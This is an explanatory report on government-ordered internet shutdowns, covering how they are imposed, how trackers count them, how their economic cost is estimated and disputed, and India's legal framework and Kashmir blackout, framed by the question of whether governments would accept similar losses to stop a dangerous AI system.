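# National internet shutdowns and governments' willingness to accept large economic losses

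## What an internet shutdown is and how a government orders one

An internet shutdown is a disruption of internet access, or of major online services, ordered by a government or another authority. It can cover a whole country or a single neighbourhood and last an hour or several years. The practice first drew international scrutiny in 2011, when Egypt and Libya restricted access during the Arab Spring protests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat*. Shutdowns have since become routine. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, with at least one on every day of the year.

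A government that shuts down the internet harms its own economy. Payments fail, firms temporarily lose customers, and estimates of the worldwide loss run to billions of dollars a year. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), offers two explanations of why governments go ahead anyway: some do not know or do not care how much harm they cause, and others have calculated that their reasons outweigh it. Only the second kind of government has shown that it will accept a known economic loss to deal with a threat.

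What does a government's willingness to harm its own economy by shutting down the internet show about its willingness to do so against other threats, including AI? A government that considered an AI system dangerous might have to switch off services its own firms depend on. Governments have far less experience with that choice than with internet shutdowns, which they order hundreds of times a year.

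### Blackouts, throttling and platform blocks

A blackout cuts off all internet access in a place or on a type of network. Throttling leaves the connection up but slows it until most services stop working. Mobile operators can throttle by downgrading 3G and 4G connections to 2G, which runs at well under one megabit per second, according to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet access. In Togo, after protests against a new constitution, the authorities throttled access from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between July 1 and September 5, 2025.

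A platform block stops named services, such as WhatsApp or X, while the rest of the internet works. Whether this counts as a shutdown is partly a matter of convention. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* includes platform blocks because messaging and social platforms are the main way that billions of people use the internet, but it leaves out blocks on news sites. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022) classes a block as a shutdown if people mainly use the service to talk to each other, as on Reddit, and as censorship if the service mainly publishes, as Wikipedia does.

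Some measures fit none of these types well. In 2025 Russia let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western-hosted web pages load, so users could connect to the sites but not use them. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, a yearly study by Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting around blocks, classifies this as a platform outage.

A shutdown can be national, covering the whole country, or regional, covering a state, a district or a town. Regional shutdowns made up 55.8% of the cases between 2019 and 2025 in the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). India had the most shutdowns in that dataset, almost all of them regional, whereas those in Iraq, Syria and Sudan were mostly national.

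A government can also cut mobile data and leave fixed-line broadband running. OHCHR points out that this may amount to a blackout for the majority where most people go online by phone and only the affluent can afford broadband. Cutting only mobile data also spares many offices. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), Iran's authorities cut mobile networks at night during the protests of September 2022, for roughly 100 hours in all, and kept fixed lines on to limit the economic and political damage of a full blackout.

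Most shutdowns are short. In the Internet Society data, 70.8% of all shutdowns and 83.1% of national ones lasted a day or less. The longest national shutdown up to the end of 2025 lasted 102 days. Platform blocks that last beyond their first weeks tend to become permanent, and those still active had a median age of more than 900 days. The typical shutdown is therefore weak evidence that a government is willing to bear large losses, and most of the evidence has to come from the few long blackouts.

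### From the order to the switch

The order behind Uganda's internet shutdown of January 2026 is unusually well documented. Before the general election of January 15, the Inter-Agency Security Committee made a "strong recommendation" to the telecoms regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). In a directive on January 13, the regulator told the chief executives of all licensed mobile operators and internet providers to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. that day until further notice. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access* (2026) records that they also had to stop selling and registering SIM cards and disable data roaming abroad. New SIM cards and roaming presumably offered ways around the shutdown. Independent measurements then showed traffic falling.

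The directive cited misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence as grounds, and it came with a short whitelist of services that would stay reachable while everything else was blocked. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) lists hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms, utilities and the electoral commission's portal among them. Whoever drew up the list had considered at least the cost to the banks and the treasury.

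Governments may pressure companies to cut access without a legal order. Where an order exists, it generally rests on a vaguely worded law about public safety or national security. National law or an operator's licence may forbid the company to tell its customers what has happened. Some companies told OHCHR that they had received threats against their staff and equipment if they refused. Operators "nearly always comply", according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Digital Pamphlet* (2018).

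The operator's engineers then have several ways to carry out the order. The simplest is to switch off mobile data or power down the cell towers in one area. Björksten notes that a government worried about pictures of unrest may need to do only this, and can leave voice calls and broadband running.

Another way is to withdraw routes. The internet consists of many separate networks, and each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol to tell its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to. If an operator withdraws those announcements, routers elsewhere no longer have a path to its addresses, and its customers lose their connection to the global internet. Governments seem to avoid this drastic method. Master and Garman compared eight methods of censorship across 70 countries in 2023 and found this one the least used, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025).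 They suspect the reason is its side effects on routers outside the censor's own network.

Filtering is more flexible. The operator leaves the routes in place and sets its equipment to discard either everything that crosses the border or only traffic to certain addresses. It can also return a false address when someone looks up a site's name, or inspect packets and drop those that belong to a particular app.

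Iran has moved from withdrawing routes to filtering traffic. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) measured how many of the country's address blocks remained announced to the world during each shutdown. In 2019 the share fell from 85.1% to a low of 54.7%. In 2022 and 2026 it stayed close to normal, between 80% and 88%, even when almost no traffic got through, so anyone monitoring only the announcements in 2026 would have thought Iran was online.

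### Why some governments can do it in an evening

On January 8, 2026, Iran's main international traffic began to drop sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost ceased by 18:45. It fell this quickly because of the network's layout. Iran has two international gateways, and Aceto and colleagues describe one of them, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, as the main carrier of traffic in and out of the country. The government chose this layout. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) cites an Iranian rule that all networks must connect through the national telecom company.

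The effect shows up in scans from abroad, which count the Iranian machines that respond. Between January 7 and January 16, the number fell by 98.7% on the state telecom network, 95.5% on commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka interpret the similar falls across separately run networks as a sign that one gateway had cut them all off, which would not have required private providers' agreement.

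State ownership of networks helps a government shut down the internet even when the country has no single gateway. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) covers 75 countries, and in 26 of them the state owned at least one of the five most influential networks. The countries where state firms had the most influence purely as carriers of other networks' traffic were all in Africa and Central Asia. In each, that influence reached at least a fifth of the country's addresses. A government can also trust its own firms to comply. It may doubt that a multinational headquartered abroad will carry out the order, Björksten observes, and may prefer to have a local power company cut the electricity instead.

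Governments also rely on licences, which private operators need to stay in business and which can oblige them to obey orders to disconnect. OHCHR treats licensing agreements and national laws on who may order an interruption as factors that determine whether a country will have repeated shutdowns.

A nationwide shutdown should be harder to impose where many private carriers own cables across the border and the law gives the government no clear power to disconnect them. The government would have to compel each company separately, and any of them could demand a legal basis or go to court. This is mostly an inference from how networks connect, and it explains nationwide shutdowns better than local ones. India doesn't need a way to disconnect the whole country at once, because its shutdowns are local and state home departments often order them.

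### How many shutdowns there are

Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The 2024 shutdowns took place in 54 countries, according to *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026). Top10VPN's total for 2025 is much lower because it counts different things. It recorded 212 major outages in 28 countries, up from 167 outages in 2024.

Access Now counts a disruption as a shutdown only if it lasts more than an hour. It counts a series of disruptions with the same cause, method and perpetrator as one shutdown, because such a series usually results from one official decision. It therefore recorded six exam shutdowns in Iraq in 2025, one for each exam period, although there were 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. Access Now found 11 exam shutdowns worldwide that year, while the Internet Society found 59.

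The totals also differ because trackers treat long platform blocks differently. Access Now counts a continuing block again each calendar year because it believes leaders keep choosing to maintain it. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after 365 days and assumes that users have moved to other services by then. The Internet Society counts only nationwide blocks that affect one of the country's ten most popular web services, according to its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*.

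The lists also differ on who can impose a shutdown. Top10VPN covers shutdowns imposed by governments. Access Now also counts those imposed by armed groups and foreign forces, and it includes cyberattacks and airstrikes on telecoms equipment. In 2025, 18 of its cases came from outside the affected country or territory. Sudan's 2024 blackout is a well-known example of a shutdown not imposed by a government. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that many blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group accused of seizing data centers in Khartoum.

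The shorter list is not simply a stricter version of the longer one. Access Now counted 19 shutdowns in Russia in 2025, while Top10VPN counted 57, even after merging similar outages that happened at the same time. A Russian monitoring group, working from user reports, counted more than 600 separate incidents in the summer alone. The two organisations also disagree about what happened in Algeria. Rosson and Anthonio write that the country blocked messaging apps during its 2025 exams as usual, while Top10VPN found no sign of an exam shutdown there.

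All the totals are probably too low, and the undercount varies by country. Access Now recorded 65 shutdowns in India partly because courts require the authorities there to publish shutdown orders. It recorded 95 in Myanmar, where the army has probably imposed hundreds of undocumented local shutdowns in recent years. China has only two entries for 2025, since a state that filters the internet permanently has less need to interrupt it. A raw count is also a poor guide to economic loss, because a two-hour cut and a six-month cut can each add one to it. Total hours are a better guide. Top10VPN's 212 outages added up to 120,095 hours, of which 55,700 were full blackouts.

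### What prompts a shutdown

War was the most common reason for shutdowns in Access Now's 2025 data, with 125 in 14 countries. Armies and armed groups cut communications as part of the fighting or to hide what they were doing. Protests and political instability led to 64 shutdowns, as governments tried to stop crowds from organising and pictures from spreading. Elections led to 12, usually around the vote or the announcement of a disputed result, and half of these were also responses to protest. Eleven were meant to stop pupils from cheating in exams.

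Top10VPN's analysts also have a category called information control, for shutdowns that governments impose in advance on security grounds, with no protest, election or exam under way. In 2025 it ranked first in their data for the first time, by number of outages, hours and cost, mainly because of Russia. Access Now lists Russia among the countries with conflict shutdowns, so the two organisations may be classifying some of the same outages differently. Under either label, Russian officials accepted disruption to everyday business as a precaution, before the particular harm they feared had occurred. A government might have to accept similar disruption to stop a dangerous AI system in time.

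## How the cost of a shutdown is estimated, from Egypt in 2011 onward

Protests against Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president for 30 years, began on January 25, 2011. Young organisers drew people in through Facebook pages, blogs and text messages, and the government responded by blocking Twitter and Facebook. Shortly after midnight on Friday, January 28, it shut down the entire internet and blocked mobile services (Radsch, 2011). *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that the government's order to operators also covered text messages, and that the stock exchange was offline by the end of that day. The internet came back on Wednesday, February 2, after roughly five days. Mubarak resigned on February 11, and scholars have since disagreed about whether the blackout brought more people into the streets.

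Within days of the reconnection, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown had cost $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD's statement, which Werthein (2011) reposted as *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services*, explains that the $18 million was the daily revenue of the blocked telecom and internet services, equal over a full year to 3–4% of GDP. The estimate therefore left out the business that online shops, tourism firms and call centres lost, as the African internet policy group CIPESA noted in *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services*.

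In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and former officials a similar amount, more than $90 million, for the blackout, according to an Al Jazeera report that Eubanks (2011) forwarded to a network operators' mailing list. Eubanks thought the daily cost sounded low.

The direct loss from a shutdown is the output and sales that firms lose while it lasts. Indirect losses come later or in other parts of the economy, when firms close, investors leave or skilled people emigrate. The OECD estimated only part of Egypt's direct loss and none of its indirect loss, though it warned that foreign companies would be harder to attract. Researchers have since tried to estimate the rest.

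### Multiplying GDP by time

Most later estimates descend from *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. West collected 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. The cost of each came from a few numbers: the country's GDP, the length of the shutdown, the share of the population it affected, and the share of the economy that comes from the internet (the digital share). For a regional shutdown the direct loss is:

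annual GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share × share of people affected

West then added a multiplier for losses in other industries. For a shutdown of mobile data alone, West included one more factor, the share of people with mobile subscriptions. For a platform block, West replaced the digital share with 0.23% of GDP. That number comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh, who had estimated what free services such as Google, WhatsApp and Wikipedia added to the American economy in 2013.

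Suppose a country with a GDP of $300 billion and a digital share of 5% cuts off half its internet users for ten days. Its digital economy produces $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day. Ten days come to $411 million, and half of that is about $205 million. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | $205 million |
| Twenty days instead of ten | $411 million |
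| A quarter of users instead of half | $103 million |
| GDP of $600 billion | $411 million |
| Digital share of 1.5% (West's figure for Indonesia) | $62 million |
| Digital share of 12.4% (West's figure for the United Kingdom) | $510 million |
| Multiplier added | $522 million |
| Block on free apps only | $9 million |

GDP, duration and the number of people affected can be observed at least roughly, but the digital share of GDP is much less certain. West took it from 2016 projections by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which had added up internet spending and investment in a group of large economies. *Digital economy*, a page by NetBlocks, the internet monitor that later automated West's method, points out that the figures date from 2012 and cover only the G20. Most countries that shut down the internet are not in the G20, and for those West had little data beyond BCG's average of 4.9%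 for developing nations.

The multiplier is even weaker. It is based on a 2009 estimate by John Quelch of Harvard Business School that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere in the economy. West's formulas don't show how to apply it, but an American example in the paper, in which a week offline costs at least $54.1 billion, works only if the total is about 2.54 times the direct loss. This step probably inflates the result for short shutdowns, because a job that depends on the internet sector over the long run does not disappear when the internet goes off for ten days. Together, the choice of digital share and multiplier can move the invented country's estimated loss from $62 million to $1.3 billion for the same shutdown.

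India had the largest loss in West's results, at $968 million, followed by Saudi Arabia with $465 million and Morocco with $320 million. National platform blocks accounted for $1.04 billion, more than any other type, but the calculation for these blocks is rough. Morocco blocked only internet voice calls, on services such as Skype and WhatsApp, for the 182 days in the data. West's formula treats this as the loss of all free online services, including search engines and encyclopedias, and applies an American percentage to the Moroccan economy. West nonetheless considered the $2.4 billion estimate conservative, because it left out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence.

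### Deloitte, CIPESA and the NetBlocks tool

*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), by the consultancy Deloitte, instead used earlier research on how much internet access adds to long-term growth to estimate the loss from a day without it. It estimated that a day offline would cost $23.6 million per 10 million people in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in countries with medium connectivity and $0.6 million where few people were online. In Deloitte's worked examples, these losses equalled 1.9%, 1% and 0.4% of a day's GDP, while halving connection speeds cost only 0.15%.

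Facebook, which is often among the platforms governments block, paid for the study, but the estimates are still low. For the invented country, Deloitte's percentages give a loss of $16 million to $78 million, well below West's $205 million even before the multiplier. Deloitte warned that its figures might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, since the underlying research measured effects over much longer periods. *The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (2018), from the Indian think tank ICRIER, took a related approach and estimated that shutdowns cost India $3.04 billion from 2012 to 2017.

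CIPESA thought that inputs such as connection speeds and online sales suited African economies badly, because much of their trade is informal and runs on mobile phones and mobile money. The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017) sets out CIPESA's own formula, which adds the internet's contribution to GDP during the shutdown, the savings that businesses lose when they cannot work online, and a premium for the greater risk that investors now see in the country. The premium estimates the damage to investors' confidence, which West had left out. CIPESA also stressed in its *Report Launch* (2017) that supply chains stay unsettled well after the connection returns.

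CIPESA estimated that 236 days of shutdowns in sub-Saharan Africa since 2015 had cost $237 million. Ethiopia's share was $132 million, for 36 days of national and regional shutdowns and a week of social media blocks. Cameroon's shutdown lasted longer, 93 days, but its estimated cost was lower, at $39 million, because it affected only part of a smaller economy. Ethiopia's total is almost exactly 36 times CIPESA's estimate for a day of full shutdown there ($3.5 million) plus seven times its estimate for a day of blocked apps. If CIPESA did calculate it that way, it applied the full national rate to days when only some regions were offline.

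In December 2018 NetBlocks and the Internet Society launched the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), a website where anyone can choose a country, a type of shutdown and a duration and get a dollar figure. According to NetBlocks (2018), it considered all three earlier methods and followed Brookings most closely, but used CIPESA's model for sub-Saharan Africa. NetBlocks's director explained the tool's purpose in Index on Censorship's *NetBlocks tool tracks cost of internet shutdowns* (2018), saying that appeals to free expression often had too little effect, "but financial figures make authorities listen".

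NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* describes its results as rough estimates. It also lists a November 2021 update, in which NetBlocks adjusted old inputs by raising the digital share for G20 countries by 10% for each year since publication, and CIPESA's figures by 20% a year. At 20% a year, a figure slightly more than doubles in four years, so an African shutdown in 2021 could appear twice as costly as an identical one in 2017 without any new measurement. The digital economy did grow in those years, but using a fixed rate for every country is a guess.

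### NetLoss and the problem of cause

All these methods use multiplication based on the user's assumption about how much output depends on the internet. None of them checks whether output actually fell. The Internet Society tried to check this with its NetLoss calculator, launched in June 2023, which uses regression, a statistical technique used to look for a relationship between two things while holding others constant. The calculator estimates changes in GDP, unemployment and foreign investment, and the risk of another shutdown (Internet Society, 2023). *Quantifying Internet Shutdowns* (CircleID, 2023) reported that, at launch, it put the cost of a recent shutdown in Pakistan at just over $17 million.

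Governments shut down the internet during riots, coups and disputed elections, which hurt business anyway, so the cost of the shutdown itself is hard to isolate. NetLoss deals with this in two stages (Internet Society, 2025). First, a regression predicts shutdowns from conflict events, elections and earlier shutdowns. A second regression then relates GDP to the predicted shutdowns rather than the real ones, along with inflation, education, urbanisation and the age structure of the population. This method works only if the factors that predict shutdowns affect the economy only through shutdowns. For example, if elections lead to shutdowns but don't otherwise affect GDP, then a fall in GDP that goes with the predicted shutdowns must come from the shutdowns.

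That condition looks doubtful. Riots and battles help predict shutdowns in the first stage, but the second-stage equation has no term for conflict, so economic damage caused by riots can be counted as a cost of the shutdown. That damage can be large. Adhya (2026), in *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, found that religious riots in India reduced night-time light, a common proxy for economic activity, by 19.61% in the following year.

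The second stage produces a coefficient, the proportion of output that goes with one day of shutdown. NetLoss then calculates:

loss = coefficient × 100 × GDP per day × days × type share

The type share is the fraction of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's worked example, the type share is 35%, and a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021 is estimated to cost about $83 million. This factor is odd because blocking platforms lowers the estimated cost of a total shutdown in the same year. If India had blocked no platforms in 2021, the type share would have been 100%, and the estimate for the same ten days would have been $237 million.

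Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) present the research behind the calculator in *Net Loss*, using data on 92 countries from 2019 to 2022. They estimated the cost of one day of shutdown in India at $67.9 million, while COST gave $1.43 billion, 21 times as much. They took this as a sign that the older methods may overestimate. But an appendix to the paper puts the cost of an extra day in India at $8.0 billion. Their two figures seem to differ mostly because they read the coefficient, 0.003, as percentage points in one place and as a plain fraction in the other. The worked example from 2025 implies only $8.3 million a day. Published figures for one day of shutdown in India therefore differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

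Their main result has a similar problem. Tagat and colleagues report that a one-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of a shutdown goes with a 15.6% fall in GDP per person. The variable in the regression runs from 0 (no shutdown) to 1 (a shutdown), so on the usual reading the fall would be about 0.16%. The finding is also fragile. When they added data on Covid cases, the link with GDP was no longer statistically significant. Two alternative techniques also gave negative estimates, but with standard errors about twice as large as the estimates. They state that they have found correlations and cannot show that shutdowns caused the losses.

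### Top10VPN's annual totals

The figures that reach the news mostly come from Top10VPN, which runs each outage through COST and adds up the results.

| Year | Outages | Hours | Estimated cost | Costliest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 19,207 | $8.07 billion | Iraq, $2.3 billion |
| 2020 | 93 | 27,165 | $4.01 billion | India, $2.8 billion |
| 2021 | 51 | 34,595 | $5.62 billion | Myanmar, $2.8 billion |
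| 2022 | 114 | 46,788 | $24.61 billion | Russia, $21.59 billion |
| 2023 | 196 | 58,807 | $9.13 billion | Russia, $4.02 billion |
| 2024 | 167 | 70,451 | $7.69 billion | Pakistan, $1.62 billion |
| 2025 | 212 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion | Russia, $11.9 billion |

Total hours rose every year, while the cost went up and down with the size of the economies involved. Russia's losses in 2022, 2023 and 2025 make up nearly half of the seven-year total of about $79 billion. Without Russia, the cost for 2022, the record year, would have been $3 billion, less than in any other year in the table.

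Some of the year-to-year change comes from Top10VPN's own rules. It stops counting social media blocks after 365 days, so the Russian bans that produced the 2022 record no longer count, although Russia never lifted them. Part of the apparent improvement in 2023 and 2024 comes from this rule. Top10VPN also counts overlapping outages separately if they affect different regions or networks, or if a mobile blackout coincides with a social media block on fixed lines. A country can therefore accumulate more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and Russia's total for 2025 was 37,166, according to Context (2026). This method is reasonable if each outage affects different people, but someone with both a phone and home broadband may be counted twice.

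The 2025 world total also includes Top10VPN's estimate of $3.73 billion, almost a fifth of the total, for Russia's 16-kilobyte limit on Western-hosted sites. This figure is an approximation because COST has no setting for pages that only partly load.

Top10VPN has a commercial interest in the subject. It reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country, and in its cost report it advises readers to install one before a shutdown. Large totals bring the site attention and presumably customers. But it did not devise the formula, and it publishes the dates, regions and estimated cost of every outage, so anyone can redo the calculations. The greater risk is that more authoritative sources repeat its figures and readers mistake them for separate evidence. Tagat and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February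 and December 2021. Top10VPN gives the same figure for Myanmar that year, so the two estimates may not be independent.

### Reasons the formulas overstate or understate losses

The formulas count purchases blocked by a shutdown as lost, although some may only be delayed. They also make no allowance for people who pay in cash, phone their suppliers or use an office line that still works. Workarounds matter most for platform blocks. When Uganda restored internet access in January 2026 but kept social media blocked, demand for VPNs rose to more than 20 times its earlier daily average, Context reports. Top10VPN still added $8.6 million for the social media blocks to the $16 million it had calculated for the 101-hour blackout.

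The multiplier can also cause double counting. A courier firm that delivers online orders may already be part of the digital share, and the multiplier then counts it again as a business that online shops support.

The formulas also miss losses in the informal economy. Nearly 94% of businesses in Senegal are informal, so many of their sales are missing from the official statistics used to make the estimates. Small African firms often find customers and take orders through WhatsApp, Facebook Marketplace and Instagram, and some close for good during a shutdown because they have no reserves, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The error probably grows as more people go online, because CIPIT's *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023) reports that the informal economy in sub-Saharan Africa expands with internet use.

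The formulas also handle duration poorly. The Brookings formula assigns the same cost to every day of a shutdown, but a firm that can postpone payments for a weekend may be bankrupt after three months, and an investor who leaves in the second month does not return when the connection is restored. The formulas therefore probably overestimate the cost of a cut of a few hours, when most purchases can wait, and underestimate the cost of a blackout of several months.

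Estimates are least reliable during war. A formula based on peacetime GDP counts trade that fighting had already stopped as a loss from the shutdown. A researcher who compares output before and after the shutdown has to work out how much of a large fall was due to shelling, roadblocks or the loss of internet access.

A government could object that these figures are all gross costs, which don't subtract any harm the shutdown prevented. Adhya's results partly support this objection, since faster mobile internet worsened the economic damage from riots by between 1.2 and 5.1 percentage points. But those results concern connection speed, and a blackout causes damage that slow internet does not.

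### Studies that measured losses

Very few researchers have directly measured economic activity during a shutdown. The best attempt, *Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023), examines a single day in the Indian state of Rajasthan. On Sunday, September 26, 2021, state authorities cut mobile internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to stop cheating in an exam. Fewer than 4% of India's internet subscribers had a wired connection, so the cut left most people offline.

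Gunsilius and Van Dijcke used location records from 3.8 million phones in and around the state. Phones could still find their position by satellite during the shutdown, and some apps stored the positions and sent them later. The researchers selected records from within 150 metres of about 108,000 shops and other commercial sites. They compared the day of the shutdown with the three Sundays before it and looked for places on the map where activity dropped sharply.

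Movement near businesses fell by about 35% in eastern Rajasthan. The estimate for the west was 60%, but the data there were sparse. Because movement is not the same as output, the researchers scaled down the 35% using the most cautious figure from earlier research on how the two are related, which gave a 25% fall in economic activity. Formula-based estimates had predicted 16.4%. The researchers think the formulas missed the effect on non-digital businesses and relied on a multiplier from 2009. In Jaipur alone, 80,000 shops reportedly closed, since even small purchases there are often made through payment apps.

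This is also the only direct test of whether people simply shop later. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke saw no rebound the next day, but their test would have missed one later in the week, and a phone near a shop does not prove a sale. The exam also complicates the comparison, because it presumably changed where people in Rajasthan went that Sunday, while people across the state border had no such reason to travel. However, phones kept working in one pocket in the northwest of the state, and the drop in business activity followed the edge of that pocket as well as the state border, which gives some reassurance that the exam did not cause it.

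Better data would settle more of this, but they are hard to get. Night-time light data cannot capture a shutdown that ends at 6 p.m., few Indians have credit cards, and the companies behind the payment apps did not sell their records. Tagat and Sallick (2024), in *The Price of Disruption*, asked payment firms for data in Senegal, where mobile money transactions equal about a third of GDP, but did not get any.

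Tagat and Sallick used official monthly and quarterly statistics and satellite images to study Senegal's shutdown of June 2023. The government had blocked social media and mobile internet during protests that followed the sentencing of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko. They associate the shutdown with a loss of $76.8 million in GDP, and the satellite images also showed a substantial decline in night-time activity. Their other figures are harder to accept. They link the shutdown to a 0.6-point fall in exports and value it at $2.46 billion, 32 times the loss in GDP. If 0.6% of exports were worth that much, Senegal would export about $410 billion of goods, more than ten times what its whole economy produces. They also report a $1.43 billion fall in share values, but Senegal shares that stock exchange with its neighbours, and a fall in share prices is not lost output. They warn that they cannot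 separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the unrest, and that businesses may make up losses from a short shutdown within the same month, so the statistics may not show them.

Data from individual firms are even more limited. The Internet Society found that 2.2% more startups reported losses in countries with a shutdown that year than in other countries, and that startups in the countries with shutdowns had about a tenth of the revenue of those elsewhere. A revenue gap that wide mostly reflects differences between poorer, less stable countries and the rest, and the Internet Society cautions that the estimates are not causal.

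Accidental damage to undersea cables helps separate the economic effect of losing internet access from the effects of political unrest. Ships' anchors and fishing gear regularly break international cables, and the timing is unrelated to elections or riots. In *Digital Disasters*, Cariolle (2026) followed countries that lost connectivity this way between 2008 and 2020. A typical break took ten or eleven days to repair. Growth in GDP per person fell by two percentage points immediately, and the shortfall reached about seven points over the next three to six years. Foreign investment and trade in data-heavy services moved to neighbouring countries with working cables, the kind of indirect loss that the OECD had warned Egypt about.

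These effects are suspiciously large. Ten days are less than 3% of a year, so if the whole two-point loss had occurred while the cable was down, the country would have produced only about a quarter of its normal output in those days. Either most of the loss comes after the repair or the estimate includes losses with other causes. Cable breaks also differ from shutdowns in that they interrupt international traffic but can leave domestic services running. Investors may also judge a country more harshly when its government cuts the connection than when a cable breaks by accident.

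The invented country shows how far apart all this leaves the estimates. For the same ten-day cut to half its users:

| Basis of the estimate | Loss | Share of annual GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the Internet Society's NetLoss example | $7 million at most | 0.002% |
| Deloitte's percentages | $16–78 million | 0.005–0.03% |
| West's formula, direct loss only | $205 million | 0.07% |
| West's formula with the multiplier | $522 million | 0.17% |
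| Fall in activity in Rajasthan, from Gunsilius and Van Dijcke | $1 billion | 0.3% |
| First-year effect of a cable break, from Cariolle, halved | $3 billion | 1% |

The two highest figures extrapolate furthest from their sources. People would adapt over ten days in ways they could not on one Sunday in Rajasthan, and halving a national effect to fit half the users is crude. But only these two figures are based on what followed a sudden loss of connection, so it is hard to argue that the Brookings formula consistently exaggerates. The formula is safer for ranking shutdowns than for estimating their cost, because it mostly reflects the size of the economy and the length of the shutdown, both of which are known.

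Mubarak's government ordered Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown before anyone had published an estimate of what a national shutdown costs. A government looking for an estimate today would find figures ranging from almost nothing to 1% of annual output, and could choose whichever supported the decision it wanted to make.

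## India: repeated local shutdowns in a democracy

India's national government has never estimated what internet shutdowns cost the country. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recommended a study in 2021, and the telecoms department replied that it had not done one (*Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee*, 2023). India is nonetheless the best test of whether democratic institutions make a government less willing to accept the losses, because it has had more shutdowns than any other democracy, its Supreme Court has ruled on them, and voters can remove the politicians responsible.

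### Who can order a shutdown

India's states are responsible for policing, and their governments order most shutdowns. Until 2017 they relied largely on Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a British-era power that lets a magistrate issue emergency orders to keep the peace, such as a ban on public gatherings. *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, calls this use of Section 144 arbitrary.

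In August 2017 the national government issued rules specifically for shutdowns, under another colonial law, the Telegraph Act of 1885. Only a home secretary, the top civil servant in charge of policing in a state or the national government, can now order one. In an emergency a less senior official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons, and a committee of three senior civil servants from the same government that ordered the shutdown must check its legality within five days.

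The permitted grounds for a shutdown are "public emergency" and "public safety", which the Telegraph Act does not define. When the committee asked what the terms meant, a home ministry official suggested that the telecoms department look in the Act for an explanation, and the department quoted the section that uses the terms.

New rules under the Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaced the 2017 rules on November 22, 2024. They require officials to publish shutdown orders, and they limit how long each order can last, according to *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India Under the Telecom Act*, by the Delhi legal group SFLC.in. The change was modest. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* found the draft similar to the earlier rules, and the same kinds of officials still issue and review the orders. Some officials seem unaware of the change. According to SFLC.in,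 when Assam's government cut off internet access in two districts in December 2025, it cited the Telegraph Act and the 2017 rules, which had been replaced 13 months earlier.

### Kashmir from August 2019 to February 2021

Jammu and Kashmir was India's only state with a Muslim majority, and Article 370 of the constitution gave it more autonomy than other states. Pakistan also claims the region, and militants have fought Indian rule there since 1989. On August 4, 2019, the authorities cut mobile networks, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley and restricted movement in some areas. The next day the president issued an order applying the whole Indian constitution to the state, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020). Parliament then passed a law splitting the state into two territories under national control. The Diplomat's *Perpetual Silence*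 (2020) reports that thousands of troops moved into the valley and detained thousands of people.

The blackout began before the announcement, as a precaution against the unrest the government expected its decision to cause. The central government didn't need the consent of an elected state government, because it had ruled the state directly since the state's governing coalition collapsed in 2018.

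Phone calls came back in stages by October, but internet access took much longer. Most of the dates below come from a list of orders in the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020).

| Date | Internet access |
|---|---|
| August 4, 2019 | None in the Kashmir valley |
| October 2019 | Some hotels, businesses and government offices, under conditions |
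| January 14, 2020 | Whitelisted sites on 2G mobile data in five districts of Jammu, the region south of the valley; fixed lines for hospitals and other essential services in Kashmir |
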